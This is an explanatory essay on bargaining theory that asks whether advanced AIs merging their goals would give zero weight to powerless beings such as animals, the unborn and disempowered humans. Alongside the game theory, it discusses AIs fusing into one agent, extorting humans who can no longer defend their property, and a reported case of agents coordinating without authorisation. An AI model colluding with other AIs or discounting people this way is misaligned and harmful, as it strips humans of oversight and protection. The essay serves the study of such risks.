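# Do parties with no bargaining power get zero weight when advanced AIs merge their goals?

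## What does it mean for AIs to merge their goals by bargaining?

When several parties want different things from the same resources, they can fight over them or agree on a common plan. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory that began with work by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, studies which plan they will choose and how well each party will do under it. Some writers on AI safety expect advanced AIs to take agreement further than people can. Instead of signing contracts and watching each other for breaches, several AIs could jointly adopt one goal, a sum of their separate goals weighted by what each AI could bargain for. This deal would also affect those who took no part in the negotiation, including beings who have nothing to offer the AIs and no way to hurt them. Animals and people not yet born are in that position, and most living people might join them if machines came to outperform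 humans at everything. The question is whether such beings would get exactly zero weight in the joint goal.

### Utility functions and the Pareto frontier

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. The standard version, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, also covers choices under uncertainty. The agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total, or expected utility. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten would not change its choices. We therefore can't determine which of two agents wants something more just by comparing their numbers.

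Suppose two AIs, A and B, must choose a policy for resources they control together. One policy gives A a utility of 10 and B nothing, and another gives B 10 and A nothing. A compromise gives each 7, and a badly run compromise gives each 4. Neither AI has a reason to accept 4 when both could have 7. The other three policies lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The AIs can also draw lots between policies, which adds every point on the straight lines between them to the available outcomes.

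### Why an efficient agreement takes the form of a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups. Suppose that each member maximises expected utility, that the group as a whole does so too, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

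A merged utility function is a function of this kind that several agents jointly adopt as their only goal, and wᵢ is the weight of party i.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017), considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them. Critch concludes that a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both players, exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with weights of zero or more. The reason is geometrical. Because the machine can choose between policies at random, the set of utility pairs it can reach has no dents in its edge. Through any point on the outer edge, one can therefore draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the two weights, and the point where it touches has the highest weighted sum in the set.

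With equal weights, the machine that A and B build would choose the compromise, since half of 7 plus half of 7 is more than half of 10. It would choose the same for any weight on A between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest on B. Once A's weight passes 0.7, the machine gives A everything. A party's weight is therefore different from its share, which is what it receives under the agreement.

Efficiency alone does not determine which weights the parties use. It allows a party to be given zero weight but does not require it. Critch remarks that maximising one player's utility with no regard for the other is Pareto optimal, though he would not expect two nations to agree to such a policy.

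The simple form of the result also depends on shared beliefs. Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each expects 27, because each is 90% sure of getting the whole cake. No fixed pair of weights can reproduce that policy. Critch shows that an efficient machine must evaluate each player's utility using that player's own beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. The shift multiplies each player's starting weight, so a party that starts with zero weight stays at zero however good its predictions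 are.

The theorem still holds approximately for a group that only roughly respects its members' unanimous preferences. Nascimento (2025) showed in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that small violations of the Pareto conditions leave the group's utility function close to a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The gap is at most half the parameter that measures how far the conditions have been relaxed.

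### How bargaining selects a point on the frontier

Nash's theory supplies what Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. A bargaining problem, as Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, defines it, consists of the utility pairs that two parties could reach together and a disagreement point d, which records what each of them gets if they reach no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the pair (x₁, x₂) that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that point:

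(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)

Nash did not simply assume the product. He derived it from four conditions:

- the agreement is efficient;
- parties in identical positions receive identical payoffs;
- a change in the units of one party's utility makes no real difference;
- striking out options that the parties would not have chosen does not alter what they choose.

The proof Demuynck presents rescales both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product of gains is (1, 1). Every reachable pair of utilities then adds up to at most 2, so the reachable set fits inside a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric between the parties, so efficiency and equal treatment together require (1, 1). Cutting the triangle back to the original set removes only options the parties had not chosen, so (1, 1) remains the answer. Reversing the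 rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the point with the largest product of gains, which is the Nash solution.

Equal treatment is the condition to drop if one party is the stronger bargainer for reasons that the disagreement point does not capture. What remains is an asymmetric solution, which maximises the same product with an exponent on each gain:

(x₁ − d₁)^α × (x₂ − d₂)^(1−α)

Economists customarily read α and 1 − α as the two parties' bargaining power. The table applies the formula to A and B.

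| What each gets without a deal (A, B) | Exponents (A, B) | What each gets under the deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 7, 7 |
| 6, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 8, 4.67 |
| 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 9, 2.33 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 |

If A could secure 6 by walking away, it would hold out for more than an even compromise. The two AIs would then run a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of A's favourite policy. The merged utility function that fits this deal gives A a weight of 0.7 and B 0.3. The two policies score equally at those weights, so the agreement must also specify the lottery. In the bottom row, B's exponent is zero, and B gets what it would have had without a deal, which here is nothing.

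### The proposal that AIs could merge

The computer engineer Wei Dai has done the most to apply these ideas to AI. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he argued that AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than humans, for example by combining their utility functions and becoming one unified agent. Merged AIs would not need law to keep the peace, which he argued weakens the economist Robin Hanson's hope that AIs would respect human property because they needed the same law among themselves.

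In a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for haggling and for enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each side knows things that the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those problems but have the new expense of keeping managers and staff working for the merged firm's interests. Two AIs could avoid that difficulty too by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their utility functions, checking during construction that it does so, and handing over their information and assets to it. Dai thought that this might lead any society of AIs to merge voluntarily into one.

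During the handover, one AI could keep its assets after the other had given up its own. The AIs could guard against this by programming the joint machine to carry out the joint plan only if both transfer their assets. If only A does, the machine acts exactly as A would have acted alone, and if only B does, it acts as B would have. Neither AI therefore loses by going through with the transfer.

Two months later, Dai (2008) described a problem with his own scheme in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. He imagined one AI that gains 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that gains 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. They cannot both succeed. A machine that maximised the plain sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had the slightly better chance. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge, because it would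 want something close to an even chance. Dai concluded that AIs might have to merge into an agent that standard decision theory counts as irrational. A milder reading is that the merged machine can still maximise a weighted sum, but the agreement sometimes has to include a lottery too. The two AIs can adjust the weights until the goals tie and then commit the machine to a coin flip, just as A and B needed a lottery in addition to their weights.

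Readers of Dai's 2019 post objected that powerful AIs may have no explicit utility function to combine. Today's systems are neural networks, and whatever goals they have are spread through a very large number of parameters. Engineers, or the AIs themselves, may be unable to isolate those goals and average them with another AI's. AIs may also be harder to punish than people for breaking a promise, because software can copy itself and hide.

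The usual reply is that merging does not depend on a formula. Two AIs could negotiate over what a jointly built successor should value, build it, and let it replace them. This answers the objection about form, but each AI must still verify that the successor has the agreed values, which is hard with a neural network. The reply is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which applies to any successor that chooses coherently and respects the unanimous preferences of its makers, whether or not anyone wrote a weighted sum into its code. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) extends the weighted-sum form to agents whose preferences have gaps, representing each agent by a set of utility functions. That probably describes present AI systems better than a single utility function does.

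In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes agents at OpenAI that coordinated with one another without authorisation. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Andrew Hall remarks on how far those agents put collective effort ahead of individual goals. Both accounts describe teamwork, but neither reports agents that negotiated weights, adopted a merged utility function or built a successor to hold one, so merging remains a theoretical proposal.

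### The claim about the powerless

Put together, the proposal and the bargaining theory suggest an argument about everyone outside the deal:

1. The weights in a merged utility function follow the bargaining power of the parties.
2. A party's bargaining power comes from its ability to help or harm the negotiators.
3. Some beings can do neither.
4. Therefore the weight of those beings is zero.

Step 1 needs a theory of bargaining such as Nash's, and an assumption that AIs would bargain that way, because Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with any weights. Step 2 adds an account of where bargaining power comes from, which the exponents in Nash's formula do not provide. Step 3 is an empirical claim, and whether it is true may change as AIs grow more capable. The conclusion also assumes that no negotiator already cares about the beings in question. If one did, their welfare would count in the sum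 as part of that negotiator's own utility.

A merged AI would be indifferent to a being with zero weight. It would have no wish to hurt that being, but would give up nothing to spare it. If it wanted the land under a forest, harm to the animals living there would not affect its decision.

### Hume and Gauthier on those who cannot bargain

David Hume made a related argument in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He held that rules of justice and property exist because they are useful to people who live together. If nature supplied everything without limit, he argued, the rules would have no use because nobody would bother to divide up goods. In a shipwreck or a famine, people seize what they need to survive, and the ordinary rules lapse.

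Hume then imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing against our will. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* identifies the condition for justice here as a particular kind of rough equality, the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. In bargaining terms, this is the ability to make the other side worse off.

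Hume's real cases are less clear than his imaginary one. He thought that animals are plainly as powerless against us as the creatures he imagined. Europeans, he wrote, had been tempted to imagine that they stood as far above the native peoples of America as people stand above animals, and had thrown off every restraint of justice and even of humanity. He also wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but he thought women could commonly break up the men's alliance and win a share in the privileges of society. Each case depends on how much power the weaker side really has, and Hume's wording about the Americans suggests that the stronger side can misjudge it.

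David Gauthier took a similar approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), deriving morality from the terms that rational, self-interested people would accept to gain from cooperation. The agreement excludes those with nothing to contribute, and Gauthier accepted that this includes animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities. Other philosophers in the same tradition have resisted this conclusion. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) argues that such theories are more inclusive than their critics, and at times Gauthier himself, have suggested. He argues that they can support equal standing in some respects for all human persons, and enough standing for many animals to require that they be treated decently.

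Hume, Gauthier and Cohen disagree about what justice requires. The claim about AIs is a prediction about what bargaining would produce, and it could be true even if leaving out the powerless were a grave injustice. Applying the philosophers' safeguards to AIs would also take further argument. Gauthier excluded coercion from the starting position because he thought people would not otherwise bargain, but AIs might well take threats into account when setting their weights. Hume held that the strong have a duty of "gentle usage" toward the weak, but they may not fulfil it, and in his own example of the American peoples they did not.

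## Does a party that cannot threaten anyone get nothing?

The argument about the powerless traces bargaining power to the ability to help or harm the negotiators. But a party can be weak in at least four ways, and they affect its share differently:

- it has a poor disagreement payoff, so it does badly if the talks fail;
- it cannot harm anyone;
- it has no veto, meaning that it cannot prevent an agreement by refusing consent;
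- it adds nothing to what the others can get without it.

A poor disagreement payoff or an inability to do harm can shrink a party's share, but neither is enough to reduce it to zero. A party gets nothing on its own account when it has no veto and adds nothing, because the others can make the same deal without it.

### What a veto is worth

Suppose two parties can divide 1 unit, but only if they agree on how. Neither can hurt the other, and each can only refuse a deal, which leaves both with nothing. The Nash bargaining solution gives them half each. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, which is a large assumption about people facing advanced AIs.

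Now suppose that the stronger party would get 0.6 without an agreement, while the weaker would still get nothing. An agreement then adds only 0.4 to their combined payoff. Nash's solution divides that gain equally, so the stronger party gets 0.8 and the weaker 0.2. If the stronger party could get 0.9 without an agreement, the weaker would receive 0.05, and at 0.99 it would receive 0.005. The weaker party's share approaches zero as the stronger party's disagreement payoff approaches 1. The weaker party can still refuse, but by then its refusal barely hurts the other side. People could lose their bargaining power to AIs in this way, even while keeping the right to refuse, if the AIs learned to manage without them.

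An equal split of the gain also depends on how the parties haggle. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models that specify who can make an offer and when. If only one side can make offers, that side has all the bargaining power, because the other does better to accept a tiny share than to refuse and get nothing. If the sides take turns and both dislike delay, the more patient one gets more. When offers follow each other quickly, a party that discounts the future nine times as steeply as its opponent gets a tenth of the gain. In another version, each side loses a fixed amount with every round of haggling. The side that loses more per round then gets nothing if its opponent makes the first offer. It can refuse any offer, but refusing would leave it worse off.

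With three parties, the theory predicts much less than with two. Binmore and colleagues describe a game in which three players take turns to propose a division that all of them must accept. Any division can be an equilibrium, including one that gives a player nothing, unless a round of delay destroys more than half of the value. Several AIs negotiating a merged utility function would be closer to this case than to the two-party one. A party whose consent the others needed would have some leverage but could not count on any particular share.

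### Leaving the table

The 0.6 in the earlier example could be what the stronger party receives while the talks are deadlocked, like a company's income during a strike. Or it could be an outside option, which the party can take only by leaving the negotiation for good. Economists have often put both into Nash's formula in the same way, a practice that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call naive in *An outside option experiment*. In their analysis, an outside option has no effect on the deal unless it is worth more to its holder than the deal the parties would reach without it.

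Suppose that two parties bargaining over 1 unit would each get half, and that the stronger party could leave and get 0.3 elsewhere. The stronger party would lose 0.2 by leaving, so the weaker party can ignore any threat to leave, and they still split the unit equally. If the stronger party could get 0.6 elsewhere, the weaker party would have to give it 0.6 to make it stay, but no more, and would keep 0.4.

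| What the stronger party can get without a deal | Split if it gets this during a deadlock (stronger, weaker) | Split if it has to leave for good to get this (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.1 |

The three economists also ran an experiment, in which the strategic prediction did well compared with the conventional one. But the strategic prediction is sensitive to the bargaining rules. In the model behind the table, a party can leave only after rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it from leaving. If a party could instead make an offer and leave as soon as the other side refused, as a trader on the telephone might, there would be several equilibria, and the weaker party would believe the threat to leave in only some of them.

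An AI that already controls land and power stations would keep using them while it negotiated, so its earnings from them would be a disagreement payoff. An AI that had to leave the talks to find another partner would have only an outside option, and the weaker party would do better against it. This difference fades as the AI's alternative improves, and if the AI could get the whole amount being divided by itself, the weaker party would get nothing in either case.

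### Contributing without a veto

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, extend Nash's approach to any number of players who can pay one another. For every way of splitting the players into two camps, they calculate how far each camp could finish ahead of the other, then use the results to divide the total.

In one of their examples, a large number of people can each produce one unit if a regulator approves. The regulator produces almost none of the output but gets a quarter of the total. If two regulators must both approve, they get 42% between them. If approval from either one is enough, neither has a veto, and their joint share falls to about 8%. With five regulators, any one of whom can approve, the formula gives the group about 0.5%. The share isn't zero because all five might end up in the same camp, where they could withhold approval together.

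In another example, the payoffs of three players depend entirely on what two of them do. If those two coordinate well, all three get 2. The third player has no choices to make, so it cannot block their plan or hurt anyone. Kohlberg and Neyman's method still gives it about 1.56 of the total of 6. It gives up 0.44 of its 2 because the two active players could have spoiled the plan, and it has income to pay them with. If it could not pay, it would keep the full 2, since the others want the same plan for their own sake.

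Kohlberg and Neyman require a share of zero only for a player whose actions affect nobody and whose own payoff is always zero. Adding such players to a game does not change what anyone else gets. Animals in a forest that AIs want to clear do not quite fit this definition, because the AIs' decision greatly affects them. But the animals cannot transfer any of their welfare to the AIs, and the AIs do not need their consent or help. What happens to the animals is therefore a by-product of the bargain between the AIs. They may be lucky, like the third player, or lose everything.

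### Nash's theory of threats

In the two-party examples, parties that failed to agree only went without a deal. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) let the parties also choose what they would do to each other. Each first binds itself to an action it will take if they don't agree. These two actions set the threat point, which replaces the fixed disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there as before. A good threat would hurt the other side much more than it would hurt the party making it, because the solution favours whoever has less to lose from a breakdown.

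The result is easiest to calculate when payoffs are transferable, meaning that one party can hand value to the other without any being lost on the way. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that the main theories of bargaining with variable threats then give the same answer. Let s be the largest total that the two parties can produce together. Let t be the lead that the strong party can secure over the weak one if each tries only to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. The agreement gives them:

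strong party: s/2 + t/2

weak party: s/2 − t/2

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they buy 100. If both go to the same place, they share its customers equally. The first earns $1 on each hot dog and the second earns $2. Their combined earnings are highest when the second earns $200 at the beach and the first earns $40 at the airport, so s is 240. If each cared only about outdoing the other, both would go to the beach, where the second would earn $100 and the first $50, so t is 50. The formula gives the second seller $145 and the first $95. In effect, the second pays the first $55 a day to stay away from the beach.

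If the first seller could not reach the beach, the same formula would give it the $40 it earns at the airport. Losing the power to get in the way would cost it $55 a day, but it would keep the income that does not depend on that power.

A party that cannot act at all may do much worse. Suppose the strong party can leave the weak one alone, which changes nothing for either, or attack it, which lowers the strong party's payoff by 1 and the weak party's by 10. Their highest total payoff is 0, when the strong party doesn't attack. An attack would put the strong party 9 ahead of the weak one. The solution therefore gives the strong party half of that lead, +4.5, and the weak party −4.5.

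The threat point gives the same result. If the talks fail, the strong party attacks, which leaves it at −1 and the victim at −10. Avoiding the attack saves them 11 in total. Splitting that equally gives each 5.5, which moves the strong party from −1 to 4.5 and the victim from −10 to −4.5. Nobody has produced anything, so the strong party's 4.5 comes from what the victim owns. A defenceless party can therefore end below zero, worse off than if the strong party had never noticed it.

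Threats can have a similar effect when payoffs are not transferable. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies bargaining theory to agents in distant parts of the universe. It includes a two-player game in which a deal struck under threats leaves one player worse off than if the two had not bargained and had ended up at a Nash equilibrium, where each player makes its best reply to what the other does.

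Kalai and Kalai recommend their solution to arbitrators as efficient and fair, not as a description of how people bargain. Calling it fair is strange when a victim pays 4.5 to be left alone. The formula is even-handed only in how it divides the saving from peace, and using it means accepting the threat itself as a legitimate starting point.

### When is a threat credible?

The threat to attack is not credible. If the victim refuses to pay, the strong party can stay at 0 by doing nothing or fall to −1 by attacking, so it would rather do nothing. A victim that knows this has no reason to pay.

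In their survey, Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often bargainers can bind themselves. They apply a test devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, under which a threat counts only if the threatener would benefit from carrying it out once the other side had defied it. The attack fails this test, so both parties stay at 0. Nash's result of +4.5 and −4.5 requires what Binmore and colleagues call "conditional commitments", which here means that the strong party must be bound to attack if refused, even though it would then prefer not to.

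The strong party needs no such commitment if it would gain from attacking. Suppose it would gain 1, perhaps because it could then use the victim's land. It would attack if the talks failed, and the victim knows this. The agreement now gives the strong party 5.5 and leaves the victim at −5.5. AIs that wanted what weaker parties had would be in the strong party's position, so they would not have to convince anyone that they were prepared to act against their own interests.

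If an attack would leave the attacker worse off, the threat needs something else to make it credible. A party that expects to make many more demands may carry out one such threat so that others will believe the next. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. AIs might also be able to commit themselves by technical means. Dai thought that inspection would allow AIs to build a joint successor, and the same inspection could let one of them prove that it had bound itself to attack if refused. But if nobody can verify what a neural network will do, threats would be harder to believe and mergers harder to arrange.

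Even a binding threat gains a party less if carrying it out would hurt that party more. With transferable payoffs, the strong party in the attack example gets half the difference between the victim's loss and its own. If it lost 4 by attacking instead of 1, it would get 3, and if it lost 10 or more, it would get nothing. Kohlberg and Neyman describe a threat as not credible when it would hurt the party making it more than the target. Selten's test is much stricter, and the original attack fails it even though the attacker would lose only a tenth as much as the victim.

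The same reasoning applies to the regulator whose position was worth a quarter of total output. Suppose a regulator who refuses approval for no good reason can expect a penalty worth half the lost output. Its position is then worth a quarter of what it was, or about 6% of total output. Penalties can therefore protect people who cannot retaliate, as long as someone else can penalize the stronger party.

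A victim might also protect itself by making its own commitment. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that a party in such theories chooses a damaging fallback only because it expects the other side to give in. If the victim could show in advance that it would never give in, an attack that also hurt the attacker would serve no purpose. But when both sides can bind themselves to a demand, every efficient division is an equilibrium, and the theory no longer predicts which side will give way. An AI that could rewrite and display its own code could probably make such a commitment more easily than a person could, and animals could not make one at all.

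### Why extortion needs something to take

Even a strong party that is bound to its threat can extract only what the victim can hand over. The formula in the attack example assumed that the victim could hand over 4.5. A victim that owns 20 hands over 4.5, but one that owns only 2 hands over all of it, because losing 2 is much better than losing 10.

If the victim owns nothing and has no labour, information or anything else that the strong party wants, the only possible results are peace, which gives both parties 0, and the attack, which gives the strong party −1 and the victim −10. No agreement can give the strong party more than the 0 it already has, so a binding threat would gain it nothing, and it would lose 1 if it carried the threat out. A party with nothing to hand over therefore cannot itself be extorted, although the strong party might threaten it to extract something from a third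 party that cared about it.

If a party has nothing worth taking, others have no reason to threaten it, but they still have a reason to remove it if it occupies something useful. Extortion is a greater danger to those who own a lot and can no longer defend it. Most living people could be in that position for a time if AIs became stronger than humans while humans still held land, savings and legal claims.

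## When is the weight exactly zero?

Vetoes and threats affect a party's share, while the claim about powerless parties is about their weight. Shares and weights usually rise and fall together, but a party can have a positive weight and receive nothing, or have zero weight and still receive something.

### Reading the weights off the frontier

Nash's theory determines an outcome. The ratio of the weights is the slope of the Pareto frontier at that outcome, which is the rate at which one party would have to give up utility for the other to gain more.

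Suppose some AIs have merged and hold 1 unit of resources. Without human consent to use it, they would keep only 1 − e, so consent is worth e to them. In return for consent, they give humans x. The AIs' utility is what they keep, 1 − x. Human utility is the square root of x, so the first small amounts matter most.

If the talks fail, the AIs have 1 − e and humans have nothing. A deal therefore gains the AIs e − x and gains humans √x. With equal exponents, the Nash solution maximises the product:

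(e − x) × √x

The product is highest at x = e/3. If consent is worth 0.03 to the AIs, humans get 0.01.

To find the weight, write u for human utility. Giving humans u costs the AIs u², so they keep 1 − u². If u rises by a tiny amount, the AIs lose 2u times that amount. At the agreed point u is √(e/3), so if the AIs' utility has a weight of 1, human utility has a weight of:

2 × √(e/3)

With e = 0.03, this comes to 0.2. A machine that maximised the AIs' utility plus 0.2 times human utility would give humans 0.01.

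The same reasoning works for any smooth frontier and any exponents. A small change in one party's utility changes the Nash product by a percentage: the party's exponent, times the change, divided by the party's gain. At the best point these percentages cancel, because otherwise the parties could raise the product by moving along the frontier. A weighted sum is highest at that same point if:

weight = bargaining exponent ÷ gain over the disagreement point

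In the example, the exponents are equal, the AIs gain 0.02, and humans gain 0.1. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1/0.02 to 1/0.1, or 50 to 10, which is again 1 to 0.2.

Matveenko proves this relation for any number of parties in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*. In 1969, Lloyd Shapley interpreted such weights as exchange rates between the parties' utilities, as Matveenko notes. At a rate of 0.2, the human gain of 0.1 is worth 0.02, which equals the AIs' gain. Rachmilevitch describes the general result that, for some scaling of the utilities, the Nash solution both maximizes the total and gives the parties equal gains.

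### Why a weight does not measure power

Because the formula divides by the gain, the party that gains less from a deal has the larger weight when the exponents are equal. Very different bargaining positions can also produce the same weights. In the earlier example of A and B, A has a weight of 0.7 when it could secure 6 by walking away, and also when it would get nothing by walking away but has an exponent of 0.9. A gets 8 in the first case and 9 in the second, and both deals lie on the same straight stretch of the frontier.

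Weights also depend on the units. If we multiplied all human utilities by ten, the human weight in the example would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the merged AI would behave just as before. So we can't tell much from a weight of 0.2 about how well humans do until we know the scale, whereas a weight of zero is zero on every scale.

Bargaining power is easier to see when changes in the parties' gains are measured in percentages. Matveenko proves that, at the Nash solution, the ratio of the parties' exponents equals the elasticity of the frontier, which is the percentage of its gain that one party would lose if the other's gain rose by 1%. In the example, the exponents are equal, so raising the human gain by 1%, from 0.1 to 0.101, would lower the AIs' gain of 0.02 by about 0.0002, or 1%.

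The humans' weight can fall because their consent becomes less valuable to the AIs, which lowers e, or because they become worse bargainers, for example by being less patient, which lowers their exponent. If e falls from 0.03 to 0.0003, the human share falls to a hundredth of its earlier value and the weight falls to a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.02. If e stays at 0.03 but the human exponent is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the share is about 0.0016 and the weight is about 0.08. If either e or the exponent reaches zero, so do the share and the weight.

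The argument about the powerless holds exactly in this example, but it depends on human utility being a square root. A merged AI that gave human utility any positive weight w would hand over w²/4, because the first small amounts raise human utility by much more than they lower the AIs' utility. It would therefore give humans nothing only if w were zero.

### Straight and kinked frontiers

Suppose instead that human utility is x, so that each additional unit of x benefits humans equally. The Nash product is then (e − x) × x, which is largest at x = e/2. This share also goes to zero as consent loses its value. But everywhere on the frontier, the AIs lose one unit of utility for each unit humans gain, so the human weight is 1 for any positive e, even when humans get almost nothing.

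A weight of 1 does not help humans much here. The merged AI would add 1 − x and x and always get 1, so it would be indifferent to how the unit was divided. The parties would have to write the division into the agreement separately. With a human weight of 0.5, the merged AI would give humans nothing, just as it would with a weight of zero.

Suppose humans need 0.01 of the resources to survive, and their utility is 1 if they get it and 0 otherwise. The AIs can agree to provide it with some probability p, which means giving up 0.01p of the resources on average. In the Nash solution, p is 50e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is how much human consent is worth to the AIs. Humans are therefore certain to survive if e is at least 0.02, and have a 15% chance if e is 0.003.

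The frontier in this case is a straight line with a kink where survival becomes certain. On the line, the human weight is 0.01. At the kink, any weight of 0.01 or more selects the same outcome, and the formula gives one weight from that range.

| Value of human consent to the AIs (e) | Utility is the square root of x: share, weight | Utility is x: share, weight | Survival needs 0.01: chance of surviving, weight |
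|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1, 0.63 | 0.15, 1 | 100%, 0.01 or more |
| 0.03 | 0.01, 0.2 | 0.015, 1 | 100%, 0.01 or more |
| 0.003 | 0.001, 0.06 | 0.0015, 1 | 15%, 0.01 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, anything from 0 to 1 | 0%, anything from 0 to 0.01 |

In the bottom row humans get nothing whatever their utility function is, but their weight has to be zero only with the square root. The difference is in how much they could gain from a very small sacrifice by the AIs. With the square root, giving humans 0.0001 would raise their utility by 0.01, a hundred times the AIs' loss, and giving them 0.00000001 would raise it by ten thousand times the loss. The ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. Nascimento points out that optimisation theorists call an efficient outcome "proper" only if such a limit exists, and that no set of strictly positive weights can select an outcome that isn't proper. The weaker party's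 weight therefore has to be exactly zero only where a tiny sacrifice by the others would bring it a proportionally enormous gain.

Such cases may be rare in practice. The economists Yeon-Koo Che, Jinwoo Kim, Fuhito Kojima and Christopher Ryan show in *Supplement to “Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2024) that strictly positive weights are enough to select any efficient outcome if the set of possible outcomes has only flat faces. The set has only flat faces whenever the parties choose from a finite list of policies and lotteries between them, as A and B did. When A gets 10 and B gets nothing, B's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

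B's weight would matter if a new policy turned up later that gave A 9.9 and B 10. With a weight of 0.2 on B and 0.8 on A, the merged AI would switch to the new policy. With zero weight on B, it would keep the original deal, because switching would leave A 0.1 worse off. The original deal is efficient either way, but A has a reason to insist on zero, because any positive weight on B could leave A worse off in future. Predicting a weight of exactly zero therefore requires both a theory of which outcome the parties choose and an assumption about which weights they would write down when several would produce that outcome.

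### Tie-breaking

A party with zero weight may still receive something. Suppose humans' consent is worthless to the AIs, so the AIs keep the whole unit, but there is also a strip of land they have no use for. They are indifferent between leaving it to humans and ruining it, so a merged AI that gives humans zero weight might do either.

Ruining the land would be inefficient, since humans would lose and nobody would gain. But if the human weight is zero, the weighted sum doesn't include that loss. Critch's version of the result about Pareto optimal machines avoids this problem by ruling out only policies that some alternative would improve on for both players. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the stricter definition, under which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. One direction of its result fails when a weight is zero, because a machine can maximise one player's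 utility while wasting something the other wanted.

Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*, restore the link between efficiency and weighted sums by maximising in rounds. The first round uses weights that may include zeros, and keeps every outcome that ties for the highest total. The next round chooses among those outcomes using new weights that include more of the parties, and so on until everyone has a positive weight. They prove that an outcome is efficient in the strict sense exactly when some such sequence selects it. In the land example, the first round counts only the AIs, so ruining the land and leaving it alone tie. The second round also counts humans, so they get the land, but they still get nothing from the unit that the AIs can use.

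The same result can be stated in one step by giving a party that first counts in a later round an infinitely small weight, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. This weight can decide a tie but cannot outweigh even the slightest gain to a party that counted earlier.

Che and colleagues compare their procedure to the way some universities assign housing, where students choose in order and each takes the best room left. The last student still gets a room, because nobody before her can use two. Tie-breaking would help humans as much only if the AIs' needs were limited in the same way. Dai imagines an AI that wants at least 60% of the universe to be paperclips. Its need is limited, so it might leave the other 40% alone, but it would keep the rest if that raised its chance of reaching 60% even slightly. If an AI could always make some use of more matter or energy,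 there would be no ties to break. And if the interests of the powerless could only break ties, a merged AI wouldn't use any resources to find out what they want.

The supplement also describes the rounds as a series of Nash negotiations, in which one group bargains first and a larger group then bargains over whatever the first group was indifferent about. The model assumes that every efficient outcome gives every party more than its disagreement payoff, so it covers how parties who join later could divide what the earlier ones leave open, but not what happens to a party they leave nothing.

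Negotiators could instead give weaker parties a small ordinary weight and let it shrink as those parties lost their leverage. With two parties, the outcome approaches one that is strictly efficient, so the weaker party at least gets what the other cannot use. With three parties, the outcome may approach one that is not strictly efficient. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which every weight stays positive but the outcomes approach one where the third party gets 0, even though it could get 1 without making the other two worse off. In this example, the third party's weight has to shrink much faster than the first party's, so it is never large enough to break the near-tie.

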